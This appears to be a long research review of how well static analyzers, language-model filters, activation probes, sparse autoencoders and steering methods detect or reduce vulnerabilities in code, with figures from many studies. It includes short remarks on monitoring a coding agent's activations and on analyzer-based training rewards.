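Readers can seldom correct for these differences, because developers of new analyzers rarely publish enough detail. Of the 246 papers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed, only 43 report precision and 39 report recall, while 182 show that the tool can find something, usually by running it on a few programs and discussing the output. Most benchmarks are the developers' own selections or small collections of real projects, often fewer than 25 projects.

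Even a correct alarm may have little practical importance. Only 11.8% of the papers report a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and 18.3% report one that the affected program's developers confirmed or that received a CVE number. The true shares could be higher, since some researchers may not have contacted the developers or tried to exploit what they found, but most papers don't give readers a way to tell.

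### How many false alarms people tolerate

*Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of programmers that recommend keeping the share of false alarms below 20%, the same limit that Coverity's developers set themselves. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, a third of CodeQL's alarms and nearly half of Semgrep's were false, so neither tool would have met that limit. Cui and colleagues cite an older study in which 96% of the warnings on several open-source projects were false.

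A correct alarm can be little more useful than a false one if the programmer can't work out what to change. Wickert and colleagues describe a study of cryptography mistakes in which programmers could not resolve 20% of the reported problems because the alarm pointed somewhere other than the cause.

User complaints are a poor guide to an analyzer's overall accuracy because people notice false alarms but not missed vulnerabilities. Cui and colleagues collected 103 confirmed errors in the analyzer SonarQube, of which 100 were false alarms and three were misses. They then searched systematically for new errors in three analyzers by altering test programs and comparing the results, and 12 of the 14 errors they found were misses. Developers who improve their tools mainly in response to complaints will fix many more false alarms than misses.

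### Combining analyzers with each other and with language models

Running several analyzers helps most when they cover different types of flaw. In Esposito and colleagues' test, the best single tool detected 12 of Juliet's 112 types, the best pair 24 and the best three 30. Six tools together detected 38, and adding the remaining two did not raise the total.

The gain is much smaller when the tools overlap. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, adding CodeQL to Semgrep would have raised recall only from 54% to 58%, because Semgrep already caught almost everything that CodeQL did. Acting only on alarms that both tools raise improves precision to 76% but misses 70% of the vulnerable programs.

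Language models can help sort true alarms from false ones. Chen and colleagues built a system that collects the lines of code relevant to an alarm, including definitions from other files, and asks a language model whether the alarm is correct. Those definitions can determine the answer. In one Juliet program, a function copies 100 characters into an area of memory that holds either 50 or 100, depending on a constant in another file. The constant selects the larger area, so the copy is safe, but a model given only the flagged function would lack that information.

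On Juliet, the system scored above 99% on F1, which combines precision and recall. On eight real C and C++ projects, it removed more than 85% of the false alarms, using a small, openly available model and taking an average of 4.7 seconds per alarm. It was less reliable on D2A, a data set with many wrong labels, where 86% of its classifications were correct. Some of its mistakes could be discarded true alarms, which would lower recall.

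A filter also can't recover a vulnerability that the analyzer never flagged. If a filter removed 85% of Semgrep's false alarms in Firouzi and Ghafari's test and kept every true one, precision would rise from 52% to 88%, but recall would still be 54%. This would greatly help a human reviewer. A reward based on the filtered alarms would penalize secure code much less often, but it would still miss almost half of the vulnerable programs.

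A language model can help find more flaws by writing new rules for an analyzer or by reading the code itself. *QLCoder* writes a CodeQL query for an individual CVE. About half of its queries detected the vulnerability and raised no false alarm on the fixed version. CodeQL's standard rules found only 20% of the CVEs in the comparison, so many of CodeQL's misses seem to come from missing rules rather than from limits of its analysis. But QLCoder works on vulnerabilities that people have already found, so this result doesn't show that it would discover new ones.

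Ceka and colleagues asked language models whether code fragments were vulnerable. The best combination of model and prompt classified both the vulnerable and the fixed version correctly in 60% of the command-injection pairs, while the static analyzers did so in none. For use-after-free bugs, the best result was 26%. The models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now almost two years old, so current ones would probably do better.

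### What a model could learn from these alarms

Firouzi and Ghafari's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an analyzer would improve training data if used as a filter. In their set, 61% of the programs were secure. Among those that CodeQL did not flag, 68% were secure, and among those that Semgrep did not flag, 70% were. Filtering would improve the data only modestly, and filtering with Semgrep would also discard about a third of the secure programs.

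An analyzer's usefulness for reinforcement learning depends on how often a secure attempt gets a higher reward than a vulnerable one at the same task. If both attempts work and the analyzer's errors on them are independent, then with CodeQL the secure attempt would get the higher reward 30% of the time and the vulnerable one 7% of the time, and otherwise they would tie. With Semgrep, the secure attempt would get the higher reward 37% of the time and the vulnerable one 15%. Real attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so ties would probably be more common.

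Both tools would thus push the model toward secure code on average. The same calculation with Tang and colleagues' results for CodeQL's 2026 release gives 16% for the secure version and 17% for the vulnerable one, a difference too small to be useful. Their setting is closer to an agent that edits large existing files, where old alarms obscure the effect of the edit. A reward program could reduce this problem by counting only alarms that were absent before the edit. For short, self-contained tasks, Firouzi and Ghafari's figures are the better guide.

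An analyzer repeats its mistakes, such as missing `sarge.run` or flagging code that uses `letters_only`, so training would teach the model the wrong lessons as strongly as the right ones. If the mistakes were random, even a small advantage for secure code would add up over many attempts, and the model would still learn to write secure code, but more slowly.

Even if training on CodeQL's alarms worked as intended, many vulnerabilities would remain. If the model learned to replace every vulnerable program that CodeQL catches with a secure one, but left those it misses unchanged, the share of vulnerable programs would fall from 39% to about 26%. If the model also stopped writing the harmless code that causes false alarms, the share of programs that CodeQL flags would fall from 20% to zero.

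## How well can a model's activations tell secure code from insecure code?

An internal detector doesn't need a list of dangerous functions. CodeQL has no entry for `sarge.run`, for example, but a language model may have read enough code that uses the function for its activations to change when a program passes user input to it. In small open models, activations often carry enough information to identify which of two versions of a function is vulnerable, but they are much less reliable for judging a function on its own.

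### The unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic researchers split the activations of their company's model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features and found three related to bad code. One is active on security vulnerabilities, another on bugs and exceptions, and the third on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden entrances deliberately built into a system.

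These features respond to more than code. The vulnerability feature is also active on images of people bypassing security measures, and the backdoor feature on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. The features seem to correspond to general concepts, which is inconvenient for a detector. The vulnerability feature also activates on discussions of vulnerabilities, so a comment that warns against SQL injection might raise the score of a safe function.

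Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, and wrote that they had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. They illustrated each feature with texts from the 20 that activated it most. These examples give an idea of what activates the feature strongly, but they can't be used to estimate its recall or precision because they don't show how much vulnerable code fails to activate it or how much secure code does.

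Researchers have since measured detectors on labeled code, usually with simpler methods and on smaller, openly available models. Most of this work concerns accidental flaws, but *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how three models recognize malicious Python packages and finds that each represents malware differently.

### Difference of means

To build a detector, an engineer picks a layer and reduces its activations on a piece of code $x$ to a single list of numbers, $a(x)$, for example by averaging the activations across all tokens or keeping only the last token's.

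The simplest detector needs a set $V$ of vulnerable examples and a set $S$ of secure ones. The engineer averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

$$d = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} a(x)$$

The resulting direction $d$ points from secure code toward vulnerable code. (Wendlinger and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their direction points toward secure code.) A new function's score is $a(x)\cdot d$, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of $d$ and adds up the results.

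Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging 3 and 7 on vulnerable code and 1 and 7 on secure code. Then $d$ is (2, 0). A new function with activations 2.5 and 7 scores 5, and one with 1.5 and 7 scores 3. The second activation, which might indicate that the code is in Python, doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both sets.

The subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common. If the vulnerable examples were also longer, $d$ would partly measure length. Researchers therefore prefer to pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version, because the two share a purpose and a coding style.

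### Linear probes

A linear probe also multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, but it learns the weights from labeled examples. In the usual version, logistic regression, the score is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a(x)+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring $p$ close to 1 on vulnerable examples and close to 0 on secure ones. The formula turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. In the opening example, the joined SQL string has a total of 1.4, which gives a score of 0.8, and the placeholder version has a total of −0.85, which gives a score of 0.3.

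A probe can learn to discount an activation that differs between the two sets on average but varies too much to help with any single function. However, it can also memorize its examples. If a model has 4,096 activations per token, the probe has 4,097 numbers to adjust, often with a few hundred examples or fewer. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained a separate probe for each type of flaw on roughly 50 to 150 examples. Researchers limit memorization by penalizing large weights or compressing the activations first. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, compressed the activations to 50 numbers. Both groups also tried small neural networks in place of linear probes and found no clear improvement.

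Engineers can apply a probe before the model writes any code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes probes that read the last token of the prompt and predict whether the code will work and be secure. *Reva* (2026) uses probing to detect vulnerabilities in real time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods need labels from the start. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from unlabeled text, and people work out afterwards what each feature corresponds to. It is a network with two layers. Given a list of activations $a$, the first layer computes how active each feature is, and the second rebuilds the activations from the active features:

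$$f_i(a) = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot a + b_i), \qquad \hat a = c + \sum_i f_i(a)\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and training adjusts it along with the weights $e_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$. A feature whose total is below zero counts as inactive. Training minimizes

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(a)\,\lVert g_i\rVert$$

The first part measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second part penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few features. Templeton and colleagues trained versions with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

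The researchers still needed labeled examples to find the unsafe-code feature among a million others. They ran a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples through the model, then fitted a linear classifier to the feature activity to see which features distinguished the two groups. But the same autoencoder can supply features for many other concepts, whereas a probe may need a new labeled data set for each one.

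An autoencoder can lose the security signal altogether. Anthropic's autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. *SAGE* (2026) argues that signs of vulnerability are faint and rare, so an autoencoder that mainly learns to rebuild activations tends to discard them.

### Probes and prompts on Python code

Wiryadi trained linear probes on pairs of Python functions from before and after security fixes. The pairs covered SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal (in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder). On 152 other functions covering the same types of flaw, the probes reached the AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 mentioned earlier and classified 72% to 77% of them correctly. When Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, their accuracy was 49% to 52%, about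 the same as guessing.

Wiryadi ran a harder test on 147 disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) whose types were absent from the training data. Developers had fixed each one by changing a single function, and Wiryadi scored that function before and after the fix. The pairwise win rate is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores higher, and guessing gives 50%.

To get a comparable score from prompting, Wiryadi used the probability that the model assigned to answering YES rather than NO. Wiryadi tried three prompts: a plain question, one with worked examples, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last column below gives each model's best result from the three.

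| Model | Probe AUROC, familiar types | Probe win rate, unseen types | Best prompt win rate, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 61% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 66% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 61% | 45% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 67% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 63% | 56% |

The probe did better than prompting on every model, but its lead over the best prompt was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, which sometimes refused to give a verdict. Its lead over the plain question was significant for three of the five models. The models' written answers were even less useful, giving the same verdict for the vulnerable function and the fixed one in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and prompt.

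This comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from many labeled examples, while the prompted model saw a few at most. The results show that a small model's activations can contain information missing from its answers, but they don't show that prompting fails in general. The five models are fairly small, and Melo and colleagues note that language models can now find previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems.

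Only two of the five models had a clearly lower win rate on unseen types of flaw. On all 234 CVEs of these types, including those whose fixes changed several functions, the smaller Qwen model's win rate was 66%, compared with 76% on familiar types, and the larger one's was 69%, compared with 80%. For the other three models, the difference was less than three points. The win rates in the table are based on only 147 pairs, so the differences between models there could easily be due to chance. For example, the 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points.

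The probes did no better than guessing in preliminary runs on flaws that occur mainly in C and C++. Wiryadi does not establish whether the cause was the language, the type of flaw or a shortage of examples.

Yu and colleagues also found C harder. Their probes were 69% to 82% accurate overall, compared with 40% to 51% for prompting the same models. With the largest model, accuracy was 90% to 100% on SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, which came mostly from Python code. It was only 60% on two C flaws, reading past the end of an array and using a null pointer. The accuracies for individual flaw types are all multiples of 10%, so each type was probably tested on only about ten functions, and one function could change the result by ten points.

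Static analyzers show a similar pattern, and part of the reason may be the same. A probe that receives only one function has no access to an array size set in another file.

### Pairs of C functions

Melo and colleagues ran a much larger test on C code, with eight open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their main data set contained 1,618 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code from real projects. They computed a difference-of-means direction from some of the pairs and used it to score the rest. In most layers, the vulnerable version scored higher in 87% to 88% of those remaining pairs. Averages for different groups of models ranged from 83% to 86%. Two other collections of C code gave similar results.

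When the researchers trained probes to classify each piece of code without its counterpart, the AUROC never rose above about 0.65. If the scores follow bell curves, a detector with that AUROC and a false positive rate of 20% would have a recall of about 38%. In the earlier example of 1,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, it would catch about eight of the vulnerable functions and raise 196 false alarms, for a precision of 4%.

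Probes on the same models' activations were far better at telling one type of vulnerable code from another, such as code with a buffer overflow from code with an injection flaw. Their median AUROC was 0.88. Wendlinger and colleagues also found that four types of flaw formed distinct clusters. But distinguishing types of flaw is different from detecting whether code is vulnerable. Both versions of `find_user` build a database query, and a probe could recognize them as code where SQL injection is a risk without being able to tell which one is safe.

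### Why ordering pairs is easier than judging single functions

A detector can order every pair correctly and still be poor at judging functions one at a time. Consider three functions with these scores:

| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Reads network packets | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Formats a date | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Opens a file | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in all three pairs, so the pairwise win rate is 100%. The AUROC, however, compares every vulnerable version with every fixed one, which makes nine comparisons. The vulnerable score of 0.9 is higher than all three fixed scores, 0.6 is higher than two of them, and 0.4 is higher than one. The vulnerable version therefore scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

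No threshold separates the vulnerable functions from the fixed ones either. If the detector flags everything above 0.55, it misses the vulnerable date function and wrongly flags the fixed packet reader. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three vulnerabilities but also flags two of the three fixed functions.

In this example, the score depends mostly on what the function does, and the fix lowers it only slightly. Melo and colleagues found the same pattern. Most pairs differed slightly in the right direction, but the scores of vulnerable and secure code overlapped heavily. For the same reason, Wiryadi's win rates of 61% to 67% on unseen types of flaw probably overstate how well those probes would do on single functions.

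Someone monitoring a coding agent often has nothing to compare a new function to. When the agent edits existing code, the old version is available, and Melo and colleagues suggest checking whether the edit moves the activations toward the safer or the riskier side. That could catch an agent replacing a placeholder with a joined string, but a small change in the score would not help much in deciding whether the original code was already vulnerable.

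Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so a relative score could be useful. But two independent attempts usually differ more than a vulnerable function and its fix. In Melo and colleagues' setting, the chance of ranking a secure attempt above a vulnerable one would probably be between the 65% for unrelated code and the 87% for matched pairs. It may be near 65% if the attempts use different libraries or split the work into different functions.

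### A prompt that contains both versions

Wendlinger and colleagues found a much cleaner separation, but they gave the model both versions at once. In one of their prompts, a program lists the files in a folder that the user names. One snippet joins the user's text to the command `ls` and passes the result to the operating system, so an attacker could add a second command. The other passes the user's text as a separate argument. The snippets are labeled (A) and (B), and the model has to choose one.

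The researchers then added each answer in turn and recorded the activations at the answer letter. They subtracted the activations for the insecure choice from those for the secure one and averaged the differences over many prompts. The secure snippet was (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter itself mostly canceled out. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the secure and insecure answers separated clearly into two groups along one direction. They did not separate this way in layers near the beginning and end of the model.

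By the time the model reaches the answer letter, it has processed both snippets and can compare them. The result is therefore further evidence that activations contain relative information, but it provides little evidence of how well they would identify a single insecure function. The pairs were also synthetic, and the evidence for the separation is a plot, with no AUROC to compare with the other studies.

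Using more than about 50 pairs hardly changed the direction. The directions for Python and C++ were also similar in all five models compared, with cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.95 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). This makes it less likely that programming language alone explains why Wiryadi's probes failed on C and C++, although the two studies used very different code.

Wendlinger and colleagues illustrate how the direction tracks security during generation with two functions for storing passwords. The tokens that best matched the secure direction were in the secure version, while tokens in the version that used MD5, an outdated method, pointed the other way. They propose using such scores for a live alarm but didn't build one. MD5 is an easy example because its name alone is strongly associated with insecurity. A missing ownership check, like the one in `delete_invoice`,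 has no token of its own to trigger an alarm.

### Java bugs and LPASS

Two other studies often come up here, but neither measures how well activations reveal vulnerabilities. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They selected the features whose activity differed most between buggy and repaired Java functions, then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on them.

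The best F1 scores on three data sets were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67, higher than those of the fine-tuned models used for comparison. But the highest score came from a collection of only 90 bugs, with a fifth of the data, about 36 functions, held back for testing. The lowest score is what a detector would get by flagging every function. Half the functions were buggy, so its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

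Most importantly, these were ordinary bugs. In one example, a function added an unnecessary slash to a database address when the database had no name. Such a mistake can break a program without giving an attacker a way to exploit it.

The researchers also doubt whether their features reflect anything the models learned about bugs. They cite Heap and others, who trained autoencoders on models with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. So a feature can look meaningful, and perhaps even help a classifier, when it only reflects which tokens are in the text.

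The other study, *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025), used probes to decide how many layers could be removed from a model before fine-tuning it to recognize 12 types of flaw. Wiryadi describes it as earlier work that applied probes to vulnerability classification, but its probes predict simple properties of code that standard tools can extract, such as the number of lines. Its reported 86.9% accuracy is for the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show what a probe can extract from an unmodified model.

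LPASS could remove a third of one model's layers and 72% of the other's without losing precision, so the early layers seem to have contained much of what the fine-tuned models needed for the task. LPASS also uses the accuracy of probes for simple code properties to predict how well a model will detect vulnerabilities, so vulnerability detectors may depend on such properties.

### Length, leakage and edits

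Length is the easiest of these properties to check. In the main data set of Melo and colleagues, vulnerable code was 20% longer than secure code on average, so a detector could beat chance by labeling longer code vulnerable. After they removed the part of the activations that length could predict, the best AUROC for each model was still between 0.64 and 0.66, so length explains little of the result for single pieces of code. In the Java data of Wendlinger and colleagues, the secure and vulnerable versions differed in length by an average of 159 characters, and the researchers suspect this added noise to the direction.

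Leakage is a problem when the training and test data contain code from the same project. A detector may then learn that one project's unsafe functions call a particular helper, and recognize that helper in the test. Wiryadi prevented this by putting each project entirely in either the training or the test data. Melo, Mamede and colleagues split their Java functions at random, so some of their accuracy may come from testing on projects that were also in the training data. The C study kept the two versions of each function together, which prevents one kind of leakage, but it did not keep all the functions from each project together.

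Choices like these can have large effects when the signal is weak. In the C study, the AUROC changed by up to 0.055 depending on how the data was split. Averaging the activations over all tokens, instead of using only the last one, raised the AUROC by 0.117, which is most of the difference between guessing and the best result.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that a detector recognizes code that somebody later edited. Each pair in a collection of security fixes contains the vulnerable code before an edit and the secure code after it. Many kinds of edits tend to add checks, handle more errors and replace old functions with new ones. A detector could therefore order most of the pairs correctly by learning to recognize less polished code, without any information about whether an attacker could exploit the difference.

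Some results in the C study fit this explanation rather well. A direction computed from memory errors also correctly ordered about 84% of the pairs involving leaks of confidential information, although the two kinds of flaw have little in common. The direction was also almost the same from layer 3 to layer 23. Early layers deal mainly with individual tokens, and Wendlinger and colleagues found no clear separation there. A signal that is equally strong in layer 3 may therefore depend on fairly superficial features of the text. It could also reflect a real but simple sign of danger, such as a call to an unsafe C function.

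Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly capture code changes in general. To test this, they would need pairs of code from before and after edits unrelated to security, such as cleaning up a function without changing what it does. If the direction also scored the older version higher in most of those pairs, it would be measuring edits. They found almost no suitable data for C, and one collection of such edits for the related language C++ has only 16 examples.

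Wiryadi's test has the same limitation, because it also compares functions from before and after fixes. Grouping the data by project doesn't help, since the vulnerable version is the older one in every project. The labels in all of these collections also depend on whether each fix removed a vulnerability.

### Comparison with static analyzers

An analyzer's recall and a detector's win rate are not comparable, because a tool that flags both the vulnerable and secure versions of a function has caught the flaw but hasn't ranked one version above the other. AUROC is a better common measure. Given one random vulnerable sample and one random secure sample, the AUROC of a tool that only flags or passes code is the chance that it flags only the vulnerable one, plus half the chance that it flags both or neither.

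| Signal | Code it judged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, Wiryadi | Python functions, familiar types of flaw | 0.77–0.85 |
| Probes, Melo and colleagues | C code from security fixes | about 0.65 |
| CodeQL and Semgrep, Firouzi and Ghafari | Programs written by GPT-4o | about 0.61 |
| CodeQL and Semgrep, Tang and colleagues | C and C++ files before and after fixes | about 0.50 |

On these figures, the probes look better, especially on Python. If we again assume bell curves and set the probes' false positive rate to CodeQL's 11% on the GPT-4o programs, Wiryadi's probes would catch 43% to 59% of vulnerable functions, and Melo and colleagues' probes would catch about 25%. CodeQL caught 34%.

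However, the comparison favors the probes, because their training data closely resembled their test data, while the analyzers used general rules. Wiryadi's range also covers only types of flaw seen in training, and there is no AUROC for unseen types. The bottom two rows differ by 0.11 even though the tools are the same, so the choice of code may matter as much as the choice of signal. Tang and colleagues' test was also especially difficult.

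The studies of detectors don't settle the matter, because they mostly compare detectors with other uses of language models. Wiryadi compared probes with prompting, and the Java study compared autoencoder features with fine-tuned models. Yu et al. and Wendlinger et al. used CodeQL to judge the code that their models generated, but didn't compare it with their detectors.

A fair test could use Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs, which already have labels from human reviewers and results from CodeQL and Semgrep. Researchers could train a probe on an open model's activations for other code, then run it on these programs with its threshold set to flag 11% of the secure ones, as CodeQL does. If the probe caught more than 34% of the vulnerable programs, it would be more accurate than CodeQL on this set. A probe with lower recall could still be worth adding if it caught some of the 42% of vulnerable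 programs that both analyzers miss.

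## Do these internal features cause insecure code or only accompany it?

A probe that beat CodeQL on those programs would show that a model's activations contain information about security, but the model might not use that information when it chooses the next token. Suppose activation A determines whether the model writes the joined SQL string or the placeholder, and activation B rises and falls with A but has no effect on later layers. A probe could detect the flaw equally well from either activation, but changing B would not change the code.

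To tell such cases apart, researchers change the activations and check whether the code changes too.

### Steering and knockouts

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates code:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha u$$

Here $u$ points from insecure code toward secure code, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with negative values pushing toward insecure code. Wendlinger and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B as it completed a function that stores a stock order. The model joined the user's text into the SQL command when steered toward insecure code and used placeholders when steered toward secure code.

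If steering works both ways, the direction can influence the code. The model may still not rely on it in ordinary use, because strong steering can create activations that would never otherwise occur. Activation patching reduces this problem by using only activations the model has produced. *A steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1* describes the procedure for a small code model. The experimenter runs a prompt that leads to safe code and stores the activations, then runs a prompt that leads to vulnerable code and swaps in the stored activations at one layer. If tokens such as `?` become more likely and tokens such as `+` less likely, that layer affects whether the model writes safe or vulnerable code.

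In a knockout, the experimenter sets one attention head's output to zero and measures how the model's preferences change. Each layer contains several of these heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A knockout can miss a head that matters if another head does the same job.

### Heads that predict flaws and heads that affect them

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) compared the two properties directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of Python tasks, each in an ordinary version and a version with an added instruction, such as to skip input validation. They collected ten answers to each version, labeled them with CodeQL, and matched secure answers with vulnerable ones to get 9,342 pairs.

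The pairs cover five types of flaw: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection (the program runs an attacker's text as code), improper certificate validation (the program doesn't properly check which server it is connecting to) and unsafe deserialization (the program rebuilds stored objects in a way that can run an attacker's code). Yan and Yao trained probes and computed directions using the 4,260 pairs in which both answers came from the ordinary prompt. They used the other 5,082 pairs, in which the vulnerable answer came from the insecure instruction, only for knockouts.

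The model has 1,024 heads. For each type of flaw, Yan and Yao trained a probe on every head's output, ranked the heads by accuracy and knocked out the top 256 one at a time. They measured how strongly the model preferred the secure program $s$ to the vulnerable program $v$ after prompt $p$:

$$m = \frac{\log P(s\mid p)}{|s|} - \frac{\log P(v\mid p)}{|v|}$$

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps longer programs from looking less likely just because of their length. A head's effect is the average change in $m$ when its output is set to zero. If $m$ falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the effect is −0.04, so the head normally shifts the model toward the secure program.

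A head's rank as a predictor was almost unrelated to its effect. For every type of flaw, the rank correlation was between −0.07 and +0.02 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th as a predictor.

This finding applies only to the best-predicting quarter of the heads. Heads with no security information might also have little effect, in which case there would be some correlation across all 1,024. The ranking for path traversal is also doubtful, since no head predicted that flaw with even 65% accuracy. For certificate validation, 960 heads reached that accuracy, and because the signal is in nearly every head, many of them probably only relay it.

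As a more practical test, Yan and Yao steered heads chosen by probe accuracy and heads chosen by knockout, using the same kind of direction for both. On cross-site scripting, steering the probe-chosen heads lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 52.9%, while steering the knockout-chosen heads lowered it to 17.6%. On deserialization, the two sets performed similarly, lowering the share from 64.7% to 23.5% and 19.6%, respectively. Steering the whole layer where probes were most accurate also lowered the cross-site scripting share to 23.5%. So probes can help find a useful layer to steer, even though they are a poor guide to the heads.

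### The trade-off between secure code and working code

Steering toward security often broke the code. On code injection, steering the heads chosen by knockout cut the share of vulnerable code from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the share of working programs also fell, from 25.5% to 9.8%.

Yan and Yao's solution, DuoSteer, adds a second direction that points from broken code toward working code. They computed it from about 400 pairs of programs for each type of flaw. Both programs in a pair had passed CodeQL, but only one worked. DuoSteer adds each direction to its own set of heads, chosen by knockout. CodeQL checked the resulting code for vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 judged whether it worked.

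| Type of flaw | Vulnerable, before and after | Working, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |

The first two rows show large effects. On path traversal, DuoSteer made no significant difference to the combined score, which multiplies the share of code that works by the share that is not vulnerable. The samples are small, with only 70 tasks for path traversal and 51 for each of the other rows. A score of 0% means that CodeQL found no vulnerabilities, and CodeQL also labeled the examples used to derive the security direction.

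Yan and Yao chose the settings in the table by trying many on the evaluation tasks, which favors the method. When they chose settings on separate examples, the combined score stayed at 94.1 for deserialization and fell only from 79.1 to 75.9 for cross-site scripting. For code injection, the improvement over the unsteered model shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9. The deserialization score depended more on how the model picked its tokens. It was 94.1 when the model always picked the likeliest token, as in the table, and 39.6 with ordinary random sampling, still well above the unsteered model's 9.7.

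On a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DuoSteer cut cross-site scripting from 27.5% to 2.0% and deserialization from 35.3% to 11.8%, but left certificate validation at 19.6%.

The kind of repair may explain some of these differences. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the fix replaced a dangerous function with a safe one, whereas 64% of the path-traversal pairs had no clear type of fix. A single direction can plausibly push a model toward a different function more easily than toward a different design. But five types of flaw are too few to be sure, and code injection improved only moderately even though 58% of its repairs were also replacements.

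The cosine similarity between the security and working-code directions roughly indicates the trade-off. If it is $c$, moving one unit toward security also moves the activations $c$ units toward working code. Wendlinger and colleagues measured cosines from 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder. At Yan and Yao's most influential heads, the averages ranged from −0.20 for path traversal to +0.15 for code injection. For path traversal, moving five units toward security therefore moves the activations about one unit away from working code.

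However, these angles predict the results poorly. On code injection, the security direction pointed slightly toward working code, but steering with it alone broke more than half of the working programs. Later layers transform the activations in ways that an angle doesn't capture, and a strong enough push in any direction can damage the output.

Models can also be rated more secure because they write less code. When Wendlinger and colleagues placed a comment about security before the code, StarCoder2 often wrote only more comments. The checkers rated 82% of its programs secure, but only 20% worked.

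### How well steering works elsewhere

Wendlinger and colleagues' method, SCS-Code, adds one direction, computed from 50 Python examples, to the model's activations at a single layer. They tested it on 91 Python and C/C++ tasks covering 34 types of flaw, using unit tests to check function and two static analyzers to check security. The share of programs that passed both checks rose in all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. On a second benchmark with five languages, the gains in four models were 1.1 to 3.3 points. On the first benchmark, reversing the direction lowered the share in four of the six models and raised it slightly in the other two.

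*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) reports more consistent effects on a narrower problem, the misuse of cryptography. The researchers built 48,000 pairs of secure and insecure programs in four languages, covering ten mistakes such as using the broken hash function SHA-1 instead of SHA-256. Their method, CrypSteer, scales the difference between the programs in each pair to the same length, then finds a direction that most of these differences share. Adding that direction raised the share of secure programs by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points across five models. Reversing it lowered the share in all five, from 62% to 33% in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the experiments here, this is the clearest evidence that a single direction can make code either more or less secure.

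The share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose by only 2.32 to 9.67 points. A structurally valid program parses or compiles and makes the required calls, but Lu and colleagues did not run tests to see whether the programs worked. Doubling the strength reduced that share in four of the five models.

Yu and colleagues use a mixture of linear corrections, one for each type of flaw. They add a correction only when a probe flags the current activations, and weaken the corrections as the output gets longer. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share of programs that CodeQL passed rose from 76.8% to 85.7%. The 2.1-point improvement they highlight on HumanEval, a general programming test, comes from a different version of the method, which reached 84.3% on security. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the best security gain was 0.7 points.

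When Yu and colleagues tried to make the 7B model less secure by reversing the corrections, two of the four versions made it more secure. They suggest that corrections for different flaws partly canceled each other out when added together. The result is weaker evidence of a causal direction than CrypSteer's.

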